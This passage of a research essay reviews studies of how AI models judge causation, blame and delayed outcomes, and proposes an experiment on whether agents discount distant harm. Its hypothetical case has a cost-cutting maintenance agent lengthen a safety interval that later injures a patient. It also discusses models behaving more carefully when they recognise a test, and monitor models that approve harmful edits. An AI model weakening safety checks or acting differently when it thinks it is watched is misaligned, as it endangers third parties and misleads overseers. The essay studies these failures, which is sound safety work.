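The document counts against the edit in the pump case because the second company's software made no free choice and the technician did not choose to hurt anyone. Askell and Carlsmith also hold a model to a higher standard for things nobody asked it to do, and the firm had asked only for lower costs. They compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. The maintenance agent should have acted much like that contractor.

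Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that training Claude even on quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects. A model trained on many examples that treat facilitated harm as less serious than direct harm might learn to give less weight to indirect harm in general.

The comparison with a locksmith also leaves out scale. A locksmith may teach a few dozen people a year. If a model gave the same lesson to a million people and one in 50,000 used it to commit a burglary, there would be 20 burglaries. The document sets absolute bans for the most dangerous cases, such as giving serious help to people who want to build weapons capable of mass casualties. These bans apply even though somebody else would carry out the attack.

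### Tests of causal and moral judgment

Researchers have given models many of the stories that psychologists use to study people. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 206 stories from 24 papers and asked 25 people a yes-or-no question about each, either whether an event had caused an outcome or whether an act was morally permissible. They counted a nearly even split as a third answer, "ambiguous". GPT-4 agreed with people more than any other model in the main comparison, at 43 percent on the causal stories and 42 percent on the moral ones.

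The researchers also measured how much each feature of a story changed the answers by comparing the average rate of "yes" in stories with and without it. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event the cause if it was abnormal. Abnormality had a stronger effect on one version of GPT-3.5 than on people, while several small models did not show this effect.

People also tend to find harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a means to an end, but none of the models clearly shared this preference. The difference could matter for long causal chains, because the harm they lead to is often a side effect. In the pump case, the injury was a side effect of saving money, so a model without this preference would have one less possible reason to be lenient toward the maintenance firm.

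A version of GPT-3.5 trained on human ratings agreed with people on 41 percent of the causal stories, up from 38 percent for an earlier version. On the moral stories, agreement fell from 32 to 20 percent. These models are long out of date and the samples were small, but the results give little support to the idea that training on human ratings simply makes a model's moral judgments more like people's.

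A larger benchmark followed in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,093 items, most of which GPT-4o wrote by adapting existing stories. In one item, which resembles the technician's part in the pump case, Janet forgets to oil a factory machine. Kate, who works in human resources but knows how to oil it, notices and does nothing, and the machine breaks down a few days later. The benchmark's answer is that Kate's inaction caused the breakdown, although oiling machines was not her job. By that standard, a technician whose job was to review the schedule would clearly count as a cause.

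Zhang and colleagues had models first identify the relevant facts, such as whether an event was necessary for the outcome, whether it broke a norm and whether anyone intended it. A fixed procedure then produced the answer from those facts. This consistently brought the models' answers closer to people's, and it lets a reader see which fact decided the result. But since the method is designed to match people's answers, it would also reproduce any bias they have. The stories are also short, averaging between three and four events including the outcome.

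More recent models still often disagree with people about blame. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. The models answered each question with high, medium, low or none, and two psychology experts had already agreed on an answer. The best model, Grok-4.3, matched the experts' answer 58 percent of the time.

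Some of the questions involved chains of command. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two buildings to shell. The general does not know that workers are cleaning one of them, an abandoned building. The platoon leader knows but picks that building anyway, and a soldier who also knows fires on it. The general is the furthest from the injuries but also knows the least, so a mild judgment of the general could reflect either distance or ignorance. A test of distance would need a second version in which the general also knows about the workers.

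Yu and colleagues also searched the internal activity of five small models for signs of five factors that affect human blame, including whether a person acted intentionally, had a duty to prevent the harm or could have foreseen it. Intention and duty were the easiest to detect. When the researchers strengthened or weakened either signal, the models' judgments changed as psychological theory predicts. Foresight was harder to detect, and changing it had less consistent effects. If larger models have the same weakness, it could matter a good deal for how they judge long causal chains, because foresight explains most of people's leniency toward distant harm.

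### Agreement on responsibility but not on fault

Other evidence suggests that many models pay close attention to what a person knew. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models in 19 configurations, some with extended reasoning. In their main scenario, two patients need the same kidney, and one has drunk heavily, smoked, used drugs or eaten badly. The models judged whether this patient was responsible for the behaviour, for the resulting disease and for being denied the kidney.

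Models and people gave almost the same average responsibility ratings for the behaviour, 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. Models using extended reasoning also stayed close to people's ratings for the disease and the denial of care. The other models assigned less responsibility than people did for both. The two groups of models differed most on the denial, the outcome furthest from the behaviour.

This is weak evidence of leniency toward distant consequences, because the moral issue changes along with the distance. Denying someone a kidney raises questions of fairness that drinking does not. Both groups of models were much less willing than people to say the patient was at fault for not getting the kidney. About 68 percent of people gave the kidney to the other patient, while models using extended reasoning did so 9 percent of the time and the rest 25 percent. Most models preferred to choose at random,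 and models rated a decision based on past behaviour as more unfair than people did.

Models held the patient much less responsible when the patient had no way of learning about the health risk, while people's ratings hardly changed. But the models judged a patient who could easily have found out about the risk much like one who knew. Courts make a similar distinction in negligence cases when they consider what a defendant should have known.

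If models judged the pump case the same way, they would probably be lenient toward the developer because it could not easily have known about the shared file, rather than because it was far from the injury.

### Tests of discounting

The effect of delay has its own line of research, in which models choose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum later. Discounting means giving an outcome less weight the later it occurs. Researchers often describe people's discounting with a hyperbolic formula:

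V = A / (1 + kD)

In the formula V = A / (1 + kD), A is the amount, D is the delay, k is how steeply the person discounts, and V is what the delayed amount is worth to that person now. If k is 0.05 per month and the delay is 60 months, the denominator is 1 + 0.05 × 60 = 4, so $1,000 in five years is worth $250 to that person today.

The main alternative is exponential discounting, which reduces an outcome's value by the same percentage for each month of delay. This table compares the hyperbolic curve with an exponential one that gives the same value at 60 months.

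| Delay | Value left, hyperbolic | Value left, exponential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 95% | 98% |
| 14 months | 59% | 72% |
| 60 months | 25% | 25% |
| 600 months | 3% | About 0.0001% |

The hyperbolic curve falls faster at first but gives much more weight to the distant future. An agent that applied it to injuries would give the pump patient's injury 59 percent of the weight of an immediate injury.

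The published tests conflict on whether models discount future rewards more or less steeply than people. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) gave models a choice between up to $1,000 immediately and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. Only three of the nine models answered consistently enough to analyse, and all three discounted more steeply than people.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) report the opposite. On a standard 27-question test, models discounted three to eight times less steeply than people, with k below 0.005 compared with about 0.013. These figures can't be compared directly with the monthly k of 0.05 in the example above, because this test normally measures delay in days.

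In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) focused more on the shape of models' discount curves than on how models compare with people. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount between $500 and $30,000 after one to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve fit GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential curve fit them poorly, and the hyperbolic fit improved as models got larger. They conclude that these models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape alone does not show this, because a hyperbolic curve with a high discount rate (k) can still discount a five-year delay very steeply.

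Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that Qwen3-4B seemed to discount backwards, requiring less extra money the longer the wait. The larger Qwen3-8B behaved more normally, requiring more extra money for longer waits, though it discounted only weakly over short delays.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Ross and colleagues tested systems from the GPT-4 generation, while the two 2026 papers rely heavily on small Qwen models. The delays also differ greatly, and a single k may not describe both a one-month wait and a 50-year wait. Ross and colleagues left inconsistent models out of their main analysis, as did Mazeika and colleagues, so their results describe only models with a recognisable discount curve.

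Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that reasoning step by step made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

Some apparent patience in AI models may not reflect a preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered models $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline of between one and five years. Only the $20,000 would arrive in time. The small Qwen model at the centre of their study still chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. Several leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the $20,000 at least 95 percent of the time.

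Taken together, the tests do not support the claim that models have inherited human discounting. They suggest that small and older models have no stable attitude to delay, and they give little evidence of how steeply the best current models discount.

### Limits of stories and sums of money

Even if a model discounted money at a stable rate, that would reveal little about how it weighs future injuries. People usually discount future money because money held now can earn interest, and that reason does not apply to injuries. A model could discount money steeply and give future injuries their full weight, or the reverse.

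A model can also match people's moral judgments while interpreting the case differently. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models about a doctor who either reports fraudulent billing or stays silent. The models largely matched people's ranking of the doctor's moral character. But every model rated the doctor as more motivated to help others when he reported the fraud, while people's ratings of that motive barely changed. Similarly, a model might blame the maintenance firm as much as a jury would without giving distance the same weight.

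Small changes in wording can also affect models' answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers could shift when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that, because of such effects, earlier conclusions about models' moral judgments do not hold up. A small difference in how models judge near and distant harms could also come from the wording.

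The most serious limit is that a model's stated judgment may not match how it acts. A model might say, when asked, that it is wrong to lengthen a safety interval to save money, but never consider who relies on that interval when it changes it while working through hundreds of files with an instruction to cut costs. The kidney study found a gap between judgment and decision even within a single conversation, since the models held the patient responsible but would not let that affect who got the kidney. The gap between answering a question and carrying out a long task could be larger.

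### The missing experiment

A search in early December 2026 found no study that varied the length of a causal chain or the delay before a harm and measured the effect on models' judgments or agents' actions. The tests of blame described above come closest, but none of them isolates the effect of distance.

The first part of such an experiment would test judgments. Models and people would read 27 versions of the same story, which would vary the number of steps between an action and an injury (one, three or five), the delay (a day, fourteen months or ten years) and what the steps involve (software, careless people or people who understand the danger). The severity of the injury, its overall probability and what the first party knew would stay the same. Carro and Lagnado's story, in which an AI told to make money hacks into bank accounts, would be a useful starting point because it already has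 human ratings.

The second part would test conduct. Researchers would give an agent a simulated office, tell it to cut costs, and provide several ways to do so, one of which would weaken a safety check. They would record whether the agent weakened the check, asked permission, warned somebody or left the check alone. Only the dates and the description of the causal chain would differ between runs, so nobody would have to wait fourteen months.

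Half the runs would include a note on who could be hurt and how likely that was. In the others, the agent would have to work this out from the documents in the office. Comparing the two sets of runs would help distinguish poor foresight from indifference.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Distance makes no difference | The agent is not indifferent to distance in this kind of task |
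| The agent makes more harmful edits at a distance, but only without the note | It fails to foresee distant harm |
| It makes more harmful edits at a distance even with the note | It gives distant harm less weight |
| Only knowing human intermediaries make a difference | It applies a rule like Anthropic's |
| Only delay makes a difference | It discounts later injuries |

The experiment would need many runs, because the effect might be small. If an agent weakened the safety check in 10 percent of runs when the harm was close and 15 percent when it was distant, researchers would need about 700 runs of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to vary the wording and the order of the options.

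A note stating the exact odds of an injury might make the office look like a test, and a model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would in real work. Researchers could make the figures less conspicuous by putting them in an ordinary maintenance manual, then check whether the agent had opened the manual.

### If agents do discount distant harm

Even mild discounts could change an agent's decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tripling the time between inspections saves $300 and creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an injury that would cost $1 million. The expected harm is $1,000, which outweighs the savings. An agent that discounted hyperbolically at 5 percent a month would value that harm at $588 if it were fourteen months away, which is still more than the savings. If the agent also halved the harm because other people would act between its decision and the injury,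 the figure would drop to $294, and the change would look worthwhile.

An AI agent that neglects distant consequences could still be very careful about immediate harm. It would ask before deleting a customer's records or making a large payment, so people reviewing its work might not notice anything wrong. Its mistakes would mostly be ones that cause no trouble for months, which ordinary testing is least likely to catch. Copies of the same model would also make the same kind of mistake at thousands of firms, whereas human clerks would differ in how cautious they were.

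The remedy for an agent's neglect of distant harm would depend on the cause. An agent that cannot foresee the harm might do better if it had to find out who uses a file before changing it. This check would not be enough for an agent that foresees the harm but gives it little weight. Its developer would have to change the training, or the deployer could require human approval for any change to a safety setting, however distant the possible consequences.

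Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried adjusting a model's attitude to time directly, by adding a signal to its internal activity. This multiplied the odds that the model would favour long-term options over short-term ones by about 3.4, but its writing got worse when the signal was too strong. No one has yet shown that the method makes an agent more careful about injuries.

A positive result would also make accidents like the pump patient's easier to foresee, which would weaken the defences of the developer and of any deployer that knew about the result. A developer might therefore prefer not to run the experiment, so regulators or independent researchers should run it.

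### If models assess blame

Insurers and lawyers may use models to read the records of an accident and suggest how to divide the fault. A model that assigned too little fault to distant parties would tend to favour developers and deployers over people like the technician. In the pump case, moving ten percentage points of fault from the maintenance firm to the technician's employer would shift $100,000 of a $1 million award. Jurors make errors too, but they differ from one another and have to argue about the result. If many insurers used the same model, its error would skew all their cases in the same direction.

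The evidence does not show that models would favour distant parties. The results on driverless cars suggest that a model might judge the machine too harshly, and so perhaps its maker. The kidney study suggests that a model might tend not to find anyone at fault, especially someone who lacked information. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the best model's answers differed from the experts' on more than 40% of questions, so a model alone is not yet reliable enough to set percentages of responsibility.

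Having the model list who knew what at each step, and letting people weigh responsibility, would be more useful. A user could also give it the same facts with different dates and a different number of intermediaries. If its suggested shares of responsibility changed while the odds of harm and everyone's knowledge stayed the same, the user would know that the model was responding to the distance between act and harm.

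The same problem could arise when developers use one model to monitor another. A monitor that shared the agent's indifference might approve the pump edit because it detected no immediate danger. A different company's model would help only if it had not learned the same indifference from similar text and ratings.
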